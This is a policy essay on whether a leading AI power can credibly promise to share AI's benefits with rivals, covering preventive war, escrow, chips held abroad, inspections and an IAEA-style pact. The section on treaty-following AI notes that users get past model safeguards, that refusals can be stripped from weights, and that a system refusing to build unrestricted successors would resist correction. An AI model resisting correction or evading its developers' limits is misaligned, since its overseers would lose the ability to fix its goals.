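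This depends partly on whether AI could shift the balance of power that far between nuclear-armed states. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Fearon doubts that it could. He argues that nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If governments believe this, a state that is behind in AI has less to fear from waiting, and a smaller share of the benefits would satisfy it.

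They may not believe it, and Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that mistaken fears can also lead to an attack. According to the RAND analysis, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely.

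Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. For now, that disbelief may be protecting the leader in AI by lowering the risk of war. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. But it also predicts that China will follow American progress closely through espionage, so strong evidence might overcome this scepticism. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could increase the pressure to act, but it could also discourage leaders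 from taking great risks against a danger of unknown size.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a probability can be low in absolute terms and still too high to ignore when the result might be nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, and this finding may matter more for benefit sharing.

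In a preventive attack, the attacker is the leader, so the promise has to come from the laggard. Suppose the leader would win a war today with 90% probability but expects the laggard to catch up next period. Attacking is worth 8 units to the leader. Waiting is worth only 5.5, because the leader can take the 1 unit available today but only about half of the 9 available later. To make waiting as good as attacking, the laggard would have to guarantee the leader about 78% of the later value, even though the laggard could by then demand half by threatening to fight. A leader's offer to share its own gains would not solve this problem.

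### When the laggard fears for its survival

So far the laggard has cared only about its share of the value. A government that fears conquest or overthrow also compares its risk of being destroyed if it waits with its risk if it attacks. Suppose it values survival at 1,000 in the example where the total value to be divided is 10. If waiting is one percentage point more dangerous than attacking, the difference cancels out everything the leader could offer. If AI multiplies later value tenfold, a difference of ten points is enough to cancel out the larger offer.

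Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. A large share is also worth little to a government that doubts it will survive to collect it. The country's citizens might prosper under the leading state's dominance, but the people who would order the attack expect to lose office or worse.

Fear for survival can also restrain a laggard, because attacking a nuclear-armed front-runner is dangerous. According to a passage Clark quotes from the RAND analysis, a laggard's leaders might attack anyway, but only if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they could use force without escalation to a general war "that could guarantee the same fate".

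In this situation, a share helps only if it changes the laggard's estimate of what the leader will do once it is dominant. Mueller includes technology-sharing agreements and reassurance through transparency among the rewards that might make the status quo more attractive than an attack. But a leader that intended to destroy its rival could easily afford to pay it for a few years first, so a frightened government would learn little about the leader's intentions from the payments alone.

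## Which gains from AI can be divided

How much a promised share can achieve depends on which gains from AI a winner can share (V) and which it cannot (D).

| Good | How far rivals can share it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Income | They can split it in any proportion | Nothing in the nature of money |
| Medicines and other knowledge | They can copy it, so both have all of it | The owner loses sales, and some knowledge has military uses |
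| Access to models | They can split it by hours, speed or version, or copy the model itself | The owner can cut off a remote service but can't take back a copied model |
| Computing power | They can split the chips, or the time on them | What one side uses the other can't, and the receiver may build rival systems |
| Defensive technology | They can often copy it | Some defences make it safer to attack |
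| Offensive military advantage | Only one side can hold it | It disappears once both sides have the same weapons |
| Status | Mostly one side holds it | Only one country can be first, though others can lead in particular fields |
| Final say over the most capable systems | One side holds it, unless they build a way to share it | Two parties who disagree can't both get their way on the same decision |

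Goods that rivals can copy are the cheapest to share. Suppose the winner of a race gets 100 in money and a cure worth 50 to whoever has it. The gap between winning and losing is then 150, and in the contest model each side spends 37.5. If the winner promises to publish the cure, the gap falls to 100 and each side's spending falls to 25, while the promise costs the winner only lost sales. To narrow the gap as much with money, the winner would have to give the loser 25.

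Defensive technology is hard to classify because some of it also helps attackers. Early warning of missile launches can reassure both sides, but a missile shield may frighten the side without one, because the shield's owner could strike first and then rely on it to stop the other side's few remaining missiles. Software that finds security flaws helps its users repair their own systems or break into other people's.

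### Prizes that seem impossible to split

Political scientists call an issue indivisible when the parties can settle it in only a few ways, none of which satisfies everyone. The classic example is a throne, which only one claimant can occupy.

Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes often cause war, because states can pay each other or trade concessions. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. When a prize must go entirely to one side or the other, the two sides can draw lots or take turns holding it. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

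Fearon thinks domestic politics is more often the obstacle to dividing a disputed good than the nature of the good itself. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two kings could have alternated every three years, but Fearon points out that this would have broken so many conventions that it was domestically unworkable. Nationalism has likewise made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for princes.

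Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war, because the underlying problem is commitment. Suppose two states want a territory worth 100 that they cannot divide. The first would win a war with 70% probability, and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 56 to the first state and 24 to the second. A lottery for the territory with the same odds is worth 70 and 30, so both should prefer it. But if the second state loses the lottery, it can accept nothing or fight for an expected 24, so it can't credibly promise to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

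It would not be safe for two governments to draw lots or take turns for the right to build the first superintelligence. The loser of a draw would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before the winner became dominant. If they took turns, the government that went first might use its turn to prevent the other from ever having one.

### Sacred places

Holy sites are the hardest cases for Fearon's view. Hassner (2003), in *To Halve and to Hold*, argues that sacred places, unlike other land, are indivisible because of how believers experience them. To believers, dividing the site would ruin it, its boundaries are fixed, and nothing can replace it, so a cash offer may be an insult. Hassner's examples of failure include the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where the lack of a settlement led to clashes in 2000, and Ayodhya in India, where competing Hindu and Muslim claims ended in the destruction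 of a mosque in 1992.

Powell's lottery would still give each side a better expected outcome than war with the same odds. But believers who think even offering to gamble with a shrine is sacrilege will reject the lottery, and the model doesn't account for objections to the procedure itself.

Compromise is still sometimes possible. Hassner counts Jerusalem in 1967 as a relative success. After capturing the Old City, Israel let a Muslim trust continue running the Temple Mount while Israeli forces controlled security. Leading rabbis forbade Jews to enter. The parties divided the site's functions without dividing the land. During the 1979 hostage crisis in Mecca, cooperation with religious authorities was important because they could interpret the rules on using force at the site.

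In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis accepts that shrines are hard to divide but thinks sacred land is easier to divide, because believers' idea of the land is abstract and need not match any line on a map. For example, successive Israeli governments from 1972 proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed over governance of Gaza in 1993 and removed the settlers in 2005.

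"Leadership in AI", like sacred land, is vague enough that a government could keep claiming it while giving away much of what a lead consists of. This may be harder for a government that has told its public for years that only total victory will do. The political scientist Stacie Goddard, whom both Powell and Sosis cite, argues that whether territory seems indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it. Sosis also quotes Monica Toft's reply that an indivisibility people have constructed may be as hard to undo as a natural one. If so, it matters what governments say about AI before negotiations start.

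### Would a lead in AI become total dominance?

Military advantage is the largest gain from AI that can't be divided, and its size depends on whether a lead in AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage or only improve the leader's position.

The case for a decisive advantage starts from compounding. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI then speeds up AI research until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that the outcome depends on how long the lead is compared with the take-off. If the take-off is much shorter than the lead, one project can finish before any other has properly started. Espionage shortens the lead and diminishing returns to research slow the take-off,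 so the argument holds only if both effects are weak.

It also needs capability to turn into power over other states. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani (2025), in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, examine three ways in which AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent: finding and destroying the launchers, disabling the systems that command them, and intercepting the missiles. They doubt that any would be reliable enough to risk a war on. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of a state's 200 warheads, the chance that at least one survives is 87%. At 99.9% it is still 18%. These figures assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. A cyberattack on the command system could disable all of them together, but the attacker couldn't safely test it beforehand.

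Jim Mitre and Joel Predd (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, take seriously the possibility that AGI could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". But they also observe that in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. A country that develops a model a year late but reorganises its armed forces quickly might therefore lose little.

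These objections are strongest against the claim that a leading state could suddenly take over a nuclear power. They apply less to states without nuclear weapons. They are also weaker if the lead keeps growing for a decade, because a state with many times its rival's industrial output could build defences on a scale whose cost no one has estimated. The sceptics are probably right about the first few years after AGI, but it is much less certain that they are right about later years.

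This difference matters a lot for bargaining. If AI gives the leader an advantage short of dominance, the laggard can still hurt the leader, which gives it some power to enforce its share. The parties can adjust the terms as their strength changes, and money can make up for modest losses of influence. In the earlier example, the parties needed no guarantee when the odds of winning a war shifted by six percentage points a period. If AI brings dominance, the laggard should ask in advance for things the leader can't take back, such as a hardened deterrent or a real veto, and care less about annual payments.

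Governments will have to bargain without knowing which of these is true, and even a small chance of dominance can outweigh the rest of the prize. Suppose each side thinks winning has a 10% chance of bringing dominance, worth 1,000, on top of a divisible prize of 100. The expected value of dominance, D, is then 100. Even if the rivals agree to split the divisible prize equally, each still spends 25 on the race, the same as when there was no dominance to win and they shared nothing.

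### Whether a small share of a vast output would be enough

AI may also change how much the parties want. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn call values "resource-satiable" if a limited quantity of resources can fully satisfy them. Plausible examples are comfort, good health and the preservation of a forest. They argue that if a tiny fraction of a much larger output could satisfy a wide range of these values, it should be used to do so.

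In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler calls goals "Paretotopian" if they aim for a future that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. He argues that when the total to be shared grows enormously, each party gains far more from reaching that future safely than from taking a larger share of it.

A laggard may settle for a much smaller share if each extra unit matters less to it as it grows richer. Suppose two sides each have 1 unit today, and AI raises the total from 2 to 2,000. If they fight, each has an even chance of ending up with almost all of it or with only 0.1. A laggard that values every extra unit equally regards this gamble as worth about 1,000 units, so it demands half. Now suppose that each doubling of its wealth adds the same amount to its satisfaction, a common assumption in economics. The gamble is then worth only as much to it as a guaranteed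 14 units, or 0.7% of the total. The previous section found that a laggard might demand almost half if the victor would inherit AI's growth, but that result assumed that the laggard values every extra unit equally.

Some wants can't be met by sharing output, however much there is. The economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional when their value depends on how much a person has compared with others, as with high office or the best house in town. Even if output grew a thousandfold, only one person could hold the top position. Military security is partly positional too, since a richer country is no safer if its enemy has become richer still.

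Other wants are unbounded without being positional. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible to exist, or as many stars as possible put to some use, can always use more. A party with unbounded wants takes more to satisfy, but it can still make a deal. A side that is content with 1% of the total and a side that wants as much as it can get are almost ideal trading partners. Two sides with unbounded wants can also gain by dividing the total, because a war would destroy some of it. Agreement fails when each side wants the other to have less, or wants the whole world to live by its own rules.

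Drexler's argument therefore describes ordinary citizens more convincingly than the people who would decide on war. Most citizens would probably take a secure fortune over an even chance of owning everything. The leaders of great powers have spent their careers competing for positions that only one person can hold, and nobody knows how many of them would choose the secure fortune.

### Sharing control of one system

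Even the final say over an AI system, which seems like something only one party can hold, can be divided. Companies routinely share control among owners who disagree, and they divide voting rights separately from profits. States could likewise split decisions about an AI system by subject, so that each side controls its use at home and both must approve military uses. A mutual veto stops either side from using the system against the other, though it also blocks action in an emergency if they can't agree.

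Another approach is to build a system that acts for several parties at once. Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) argue for research on this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). Parties that can share control of a powerful system have less reason to race to build their own. Shared control should also discourage gambles that only one of them would take. For this to work, the parties must agree on what the system should do, and they may disagree about facts as well as aims.

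Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove what form a Pareto-optimal policy takes in that case. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. If the parties share the same beliefs, the system can give each party's interests a fixed weight, as an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights can leave both worse off. The system should instead judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and multiply the party's weight by the probability it had assigned to what the system has since observed, so a party that predicted better gains influence.

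In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Halving the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

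The theorem produces the same result. Suppose the weights start equal and the cake turns out to be red. The robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so Alice gets it all. If each had been only 60% sure, the scores would have been 18 and 20, and the robot would have halved the cake, so a small disagreement about a single event may not affect how the robot divides it.

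Shifts in weight add up over a long agreement. Suppose two states own a system jortly, with equal weights, and three events happen in a row that the first state had each given a probability of 80% and the second 40%. The first state's weight doubles relative to the second's each time, so it ends up eight times as large, or 89% of the total. The second state agreed to this because it expected its own predictions to do better. It now has little influence over a system that it helped to build and may still be able to sabotage.

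Critch and Russell hope that such terms will make negotiations more successful, but acknowledge that this depends on the parties remaining willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled. This is another case of the commitment problem, since the terms that look most attractive at signing may be the hardest to keep.

A guaranteed minimum would help keep the loser from breaking the agreement. Suppose Bob could get a payoff of 10 by breaking it after losing. If a quarter of the cake is worth 10 and three-quarters is worth 25, the robot could give the better predictor three-quarters and the other a quarter. The loser would then gain nothing by breaking the agreement. Each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, which is less than the 27 from betting the whole cake but more than the 20 from halving it. The states could likewise guarantee each side enough influence that sabotage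 would not be worthwhile. They could also try to settle their factual disagreements before signing, since parties with the same beliefs have nothing to bet on and their weights would not change.

The theorem assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and does not revise its own in response. Rival governments would have reason to misstate their beliefs to get better terms. Critch and Russell also leave for later work the case in which the owners keep some active control over the system after building it. States would want that control, and a state that could influence what the system observes could make its own predictions look accurate.

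## How a leader can make its promise believable

A leader may sincerely intend to share and still fail to prevent an attack, because its rival can't see its intentions and expects it to become too strong to punish if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest study how the United States could overcome this problem for a different promise, never to "trample" another country by using powerful AI to threaten its survival. They think this promise serves the United States' own interests, because a war with a major rival would do it great harm even if it won.

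Most of their reasoning also applies to a promise to share income. But paying a share costs even a well-meaning leader money every year, whereas a leader with no wish to conquer anyone loses nothing by holding back. A rival that trusts the leader's character may therefore still doubt that it will be paid. However, a leader gains much less by withholding a tenth of its income than by conquering a rival, so a smaller penalty can deter nonpayment.

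### Penalties that shrink and aims that change

A penalty that would hurt the leader today may matter little once the leader has powerful AI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose a country with an annual output of $30 trillion will forfeit $1 trillion if it breaks its promise. That is 3.3% of its annual output now, but only 0.33% if AI multiplies output by ten. AI may also make breaking the promise far more profitable.

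The leader's aims may also change, which is called the type shift problem. Elections and appointments bring in new people, and those already in office may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. A record of restraint is weak evidence that the leader will stay restrained, because no official has ever held that much power.

In their model, a little doubt can be enough to cause an attack. The rival must decide whether to attack before the leader becomes dominant. Suppose each side would lose 20 from an attack, while the rival would lose 200 if the leader trampled it. The rival attacks if it thinks its chance of being trampled is above 20/200, or 10%. It might trust the leader's present government completely and still attack because it sees a 15% chance that the next one will trample it.

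That calculation assumes that no penalty would restrain the next government. A large enough penalty would restrain any government, so negotiators should set it high enough to work on a successor that wants dominance much more than today's leaders do.

### Which signals an aggressive leader would copy

Governments try to prove their intentions with costly signals, actions whose cost either reveals what the sender wants or changes what it will want to do later. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's division of these into four kinds. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by trampling its rival, a restrained leader would gain nothing, and the signal costs 110. Once dominant, the aggressive leader faces these payoffs:

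| Signal | If it tramples its rival | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: it pays only if it breaks its promise | −10 | 0 |
| Sunk cost: it pays at the start | −10 | −110 |
| Installment cost: it pays later, whatever it does | −10 | −110 |
| Reducible cost: it pays at the start and gets a refund if it keeps its promise | −10 | 0 |

Tying hands usually means making a public promise and relying on voters and other countries to punish the government for breaking it. Even an aggressive leader would make the promise, because making it carries no penalty and averts an attack. If the penalty for breaking it exceeded the 100 to be gained, the leader would also keep it, and the rival would be safe without learning which kind of leader it faced. If the penalty were 30, the leader would break the promise for a net gain of 70.

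Public anger may do little to deter a dominant leader. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their country gained by it, and a dominant country would depend less on what others thought of it. Patell and Guest think the leader would still have some reason to keep its promise, since breaking it would mean ruling as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its rivals instead, but they doubt that this is enough.

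In one version of the model, an aggressive leader reveals that it is aggressive by refusing to promise. This happens only if the penalty is at least 120 and the leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that its rival will catch up.

A few years of early payments would reveal little about a leader's intentions, because the money is gone whatever the leader does next. Suppose a leader would lose 20 if its rival attacked, and an aggressive leader could gain 100 later if there were peace now. The aggressive leader would pay up to 120 to avoid an attack, while a restrained leader would pay only 20. The aggressive leader would therefore match any payment a restrained one would make, and the rival would learn nothing from it. The payments may still make the recipient richer or better able to defend itself.

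Installment costs are paid later, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. An aggressive leader would accept them for the same reason. A yearly share of AI revenue looks similar but is even weaker, because a dominant leader could stop paying.

A deposit is a reducible cost. If it is worth more than 100, it stops even an aggressive leader, and it doesn't rely on angry voters or on foreign governments that still have leverage. But if the rival attacks anyway, the leader may lose the deposit as well as bearing the cost of the war, for a total loss of 130 in this example instead of 20.

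A deposit that backs a promised share must be worth at least what the leader would save by never paying again. In the earlier example without growth, where the laggard needed 39% of later value, stopping for good would save the leader about 3.9 units, or nearly four periods of the two sides' combined output. No government would lock away that much cash, though it might pledge an asset it could keep using.

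### Hostages, kings and creditors

Economists call such pledges hostages and have long studied them. Oliver Williamson, in *Credible Commitments* (1983), considered a supplier that must build a specialised plant to serve one buyer. A careful supplier won't build it, because the buyer could then cancel or demand a lower price. If the buyer puts up something that it will lose by cancelling, such as its own investment in equipment that is useless without that supplier, both can go ahead. The best hostage matters a lot to the giver but little to the holder. Williamson's example was a king who loves his two daughters equally and should offer the ugly one, because a holder who values the hostage might invent a breach in order to keep it.

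These commitments held because each firm would have lost something valuable by ending the relationship and neither could take its hostage back by force, whereas a dominant state could. *Commitment, Coercion and Markets* points out that markets need both institutions that enforce contracts and institutions that stop people with coercive power from abusing other people's property.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes how England built such institutions. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money and then repaid late or on worse terms. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to tax, judges gained independence from the king, and everyone remembered that Parliament's supporters had executed one king and driven out another. This made lenders more willing to lend to the government, whose debt rose from about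 £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade.

The promise held because people other than the king could enforce it. He accepted this because he needed their money for a war with France. The political scientist David Stasavage later argued that the Crown's credit also depended on which party controlled Parliament, and was best under the Whigs, whose supporters included many lenders. An AI leader might not need anyone else's money, and its foreign rival has no seats in its legislature with which to enforce a promise.

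Medieval merchants were outsiders too. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argue that rulers encouraged them to form guilds, which could organise a boycott if a ruler robbed a member. On this account, rulers shared power so that merchants, the weaker party, would believe their promises. According to notes on the study at adambrown.info, trade grew after guilds formed, which suggests that the guilds did more than protect their members from competition.

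Patell and Guest similarly propose giving Congress more say over the American government's use of force. They also show how easily such a law could fail to cover the attacks it was meant for. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as one that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might do neither. Presidents can also limit what they tell Congress about covert operations. Some reassurances could alarm a rival. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for secret weapons developed with AI, other countries might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon.

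### Assets in escrow and chips abroad

In escrow, the leader hands assets to an independent third party, which returns them if the leader keeps its promise and keeps or destroys them if the leader doesn't. If the leader promised to share benefits, the third party could instead give the assets to whoever was supposed to receive the share.

The parties have to decide when the leader gets its assets back. If they fix a date, an aggressive leader can wait for it and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest returning the assets some years after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI development, which would give the rival a limited period of safety to catch up or negotiate. The amount is also hard to set, since a deposit small enough for politicians to approve today may be trivial later. The leader could add to the deposit as its economy grows, or pledge things that AI can't make more plentiful,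 such as prized historical artefacts.

A dominant leader might also take the deposit back by force. If the holder can destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack, the leader has to strike the holder and the rival at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

Using AI chips as the deposit avoids the problem of when to return it. The leader would keep a large number of chips in a country it has little control over, and would train and run its models on them remotely for as long as it liked. If the leader broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Because the leader could still use the chips, it could pledge far more in chips than in cash.

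Chips are a poor hostage by Williamson's standard, though, because the host would like to own them, and a host with its own AI ambitions might seize them on a pretext. Destroying the chips after a breach would remove that temptation, but a laggard that had not received its share would still have nothing. If the leader has promised a share, a better penalty might be to give the laggard computing time on the chips until the leader pays.

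The leader can also weaken the threat by adding chips at home. If 40% of its chips are abroad and it then triples the number at home, the share abroad falls to 18%. An agreement would therefore have to set the share of chips kept abroad, and someone would have to count the chips at home. The leader can weaken the threat further by keeping copies of any models it trained on the chips abroad.

A leader could also arrange an automatic punishment for breaking its promise. Patell and Guest describe a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. They compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Under a promise to share revenue, a missed payment could likewise trigger a penalty unless the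 parties agreed to waive it. A false alarm, which an enemy might fake, could also trigger the punishment.

### AI that refuses orders, and limits built into hardware

Escrow penalizes a leader for breaking its promise. A leader could also try to make breaking the promise impossible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls this a "hard" commitment device, and calls a device that only changes incentives "soft".

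Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that governments use AI agents that obey orders, but first check them against a particular treaty and refuse any that would breach it. They suggest that this could make a promise to share AI's benefits nearly irrevocable. For example, if such agents ran the leader's payment systems, they would refuse an official's order to stop the transfers. Because the leader hands nothing over and the laggard can't seize anything, the promise is only as strong as the leader's dependence on these agents.

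Without such limits, AI agents could make promises less believable than they are now. When ordered to break a treaty, some officials refuse, leak the order to the press or worry about being prosecuted. An agent loyal only to its government would do none of these things. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

One objection to treaty-following agents is that nobody knows how to make them reliable enough. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions, on technical grounds, the assumption that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. Users regularly get models to do things that the developers tried to prevent. Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can also easily remove its refusals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that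 treaty rules change over time, which makes them harder to train into a model than a permanent rule against making biological weapons.

The leader could also use a treaty-following system to build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to help build a successor that lacks them. But such a system would resist correction if its developers found a fault in its goals, and someone could use the same technique to entrench bad principles. More modestly, companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that describe how their models should behave. Anyone determined to get round this could, but it would still be a signal of intent.

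Limits built into hardware could restrict what developers are able to train or run. The leading proposal is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The leader would give up certain capabilities, and the rival would have nothing to seize. The technology may need several more years of development. The limits might also have to be very broad, because a system with no obviously threatening skills could still help invent a weapon through ordinary research. A rule strict enough to prevent that would block much useful science.

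Weapons can also have built-in limits. A missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace, which only requires tracking its own location. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to determine whether an attack has happened, and either side might try to deceive it. Neither limit would reassure a rival much if the leader also kept a large arsenal without such limits.

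*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that better commitment devices could also enable extortion and brinkmanship. A state that could bind its AI to pay a share could also bind it to attack unless others gave in. Patell and Guest add that if the United States could make binding promises, adversaries might pressure it into making unreasonable ones.

### How much assurance a rival needs

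Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, recommend studying soft commitments to share benefits because hard ones are "likely technically infeasible", a claim they make in passing and don't argue for. Their examples of soft commitments are computing power set aside for others, credits for using a model, and joint research. Elsewhere in this research agenda, they list a credible guarantee of benefit sharing as one way a dominant project might use its advantage without violence.

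They are right about current technology, since nobody has built any of the hard devices to the standard a frightened government would demand. Patell and Guest also concede that if a rival is sure that the United States wants to trample it and will become dominant, reassuring it would take major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs. But they think real governments will be much less certain. A rival may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. It may also expect any dominance to be temporary, in which case the promise only has to hold until the rival catches up.

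Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then achieve it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then trample the rival. Together, these imply a 15% chance of being trampled, which is above the 10% threshold for attack in the earlier example. A promise that lowered the 60% to just under 40% would prevent the attack, even though the rival would still be far from trusting the United States.

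This reply works best early on. Once the rival is sure that dominance is possible and that the United States is about to achieve it, the chance of trampling alone has to be below 10%. Weak signals could therefore keep the peace for years and fail just before the leader becomes dominant. That is a reason to use the time to build stronger devices and to agree terms while neither side knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could both accept such a deal now, because each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. An early deal is easier to reach, but it still needs a way to hold the winner to its terms.

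A promise of money can be less believable than a promise of survival and still work. In the example without growth, the leader was willing to guarantee up to 61% of later value. If the laggard thinks there is a 64% chance that the leader will pay, that offer is worth about 39% to it, which is just enough for the offer to work. This applies only if the laggard is weighing gains and does not fear for its survival.

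### What inspectors would have to check

A fixed payment is the easiest promise to verify, because the recipient only has to check its bank account. Verifying a promised percentage of AI income also requires a definition of AI income and access to the accounts of the companies that earn it. Those companies could move profits abroad or spend them on expansion, leaving little to share. And a government that used AI to run its factories or design its weapons might gain enormously without earning anything an auditor would record.

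If a leader promises access to its AI, the recipient can test the model it gets, but the provider could still slow the service down, weaken its answers on certain subjects or keep a better model for itself. Inspectors could send the same tasks through a foreign account and a domestic one and compare the results, without telling the provider which tasks were tests. It would be much harder to show that the provider had no better model, and no test can show that the provider won't cut off the service later.

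Restraint is the hardest to verify. Inspectors would need to establish that the leader's known AI systems can't or won't help trample a rival, and that the leader has no unknown ones. They would have to test the known systems without learning how to build them, and make sure nobody had retrained them since. To rule out unknown systems, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country. They would also have to examine weapons that AI had helped design, which could be dangerous even if the AI itself was harmless.

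Such inspections could reveal military secrets and tell a rival where to strike. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the same conflict between transparency and security has undermined past arms control agreements. They hope treaty-following agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the agents a government uses are the ones it showed them.

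## Offering access in exchange for not building

A leader could also offer a laggard its technology on condition that the laggard stops trying to build something more dangerous. The laggard would get useful AI without the expense of developing it, and the leader would no longer have to fear being overtaken. The model is the nuclear bargain, in which most countries promised not to build the bomb and expected help with nuclear power in return. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager named *The IAEA Solution* after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries run them safely. They ask when two rivals would keep such a bargain if no higher authority could enforce it.

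### A pact that enforces itself

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states build up AI knowledge, and the leader starts with more of it. Either may reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows how much knowledge that takes. Each round has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, and may also cause an accident that harms both.
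3. Both learn whether anyone has reached transformative AI.
4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

A discovery brings income in every later round. A state that has the discovery alone gets all the income, and if two states have it, they split the income. Winning the race brings a further benefit in every later round, and losing it brings a penalty.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same until the leader wins. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, both go back to racing permanently.

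An example in *The IAEA Solution* shows what each side gains. A discovery is worth 0.9 a round, and research costs 1 a round. Each state that does research causes accidents that lower each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 a round. Winning the race is worth 1 a round and losing is worth −4. When the leader hands over a discovery, it loses 0.45 a round. In return, accidents halve and the leader no longer risks losing the race, which would leave it 5 a round worse off than winning. The laggard saves 1.25 a round in research and accidents and gains 0.45 a round for each discovery it receives, but it gives up its chance of winning.

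With these numbers, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to stop. If the leader is three or more ahead, it will probably win anyway, so it won't share. Making defeat less harmful does not help here. If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any distance, but the leader would never keep it. In the contest model, a smaller gap between winning and losing always reduced effort, so the two models imply opposite policies in this case.

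The distance between the two sides matters less when ordinary discoveries are worth either little or a great deal. In the first case, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out even without a pact. In the second, both sides keep researching whatever the distance.

Paying a rival not to race would sometimes fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays the laggard not to race, its lead grows every round until the laggard would not race even without the payments. The leader would then stop paying. Expecting this, the laggard plans to start racing while it still has a chance, so the leader plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the start, so neither agrees to a deal. Shared technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. This matters most when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long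 way off. In some other cases in the model, only cash works.

The pact can work even when one side cannot fully observe the other. In one extension of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if there is an accident. The laggard may still prefer to comply, because cheating means paying for research and risking accidents to get knowledge that the leader mostly shares for free. In another extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it shares one on a fixed schedule. That pact can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader that has discovered nothing for a while from one that is cheating. Each extension lets only one side hide its actions, and Stafford and Trager do not show that the pact would survive if both could cheat in secret.

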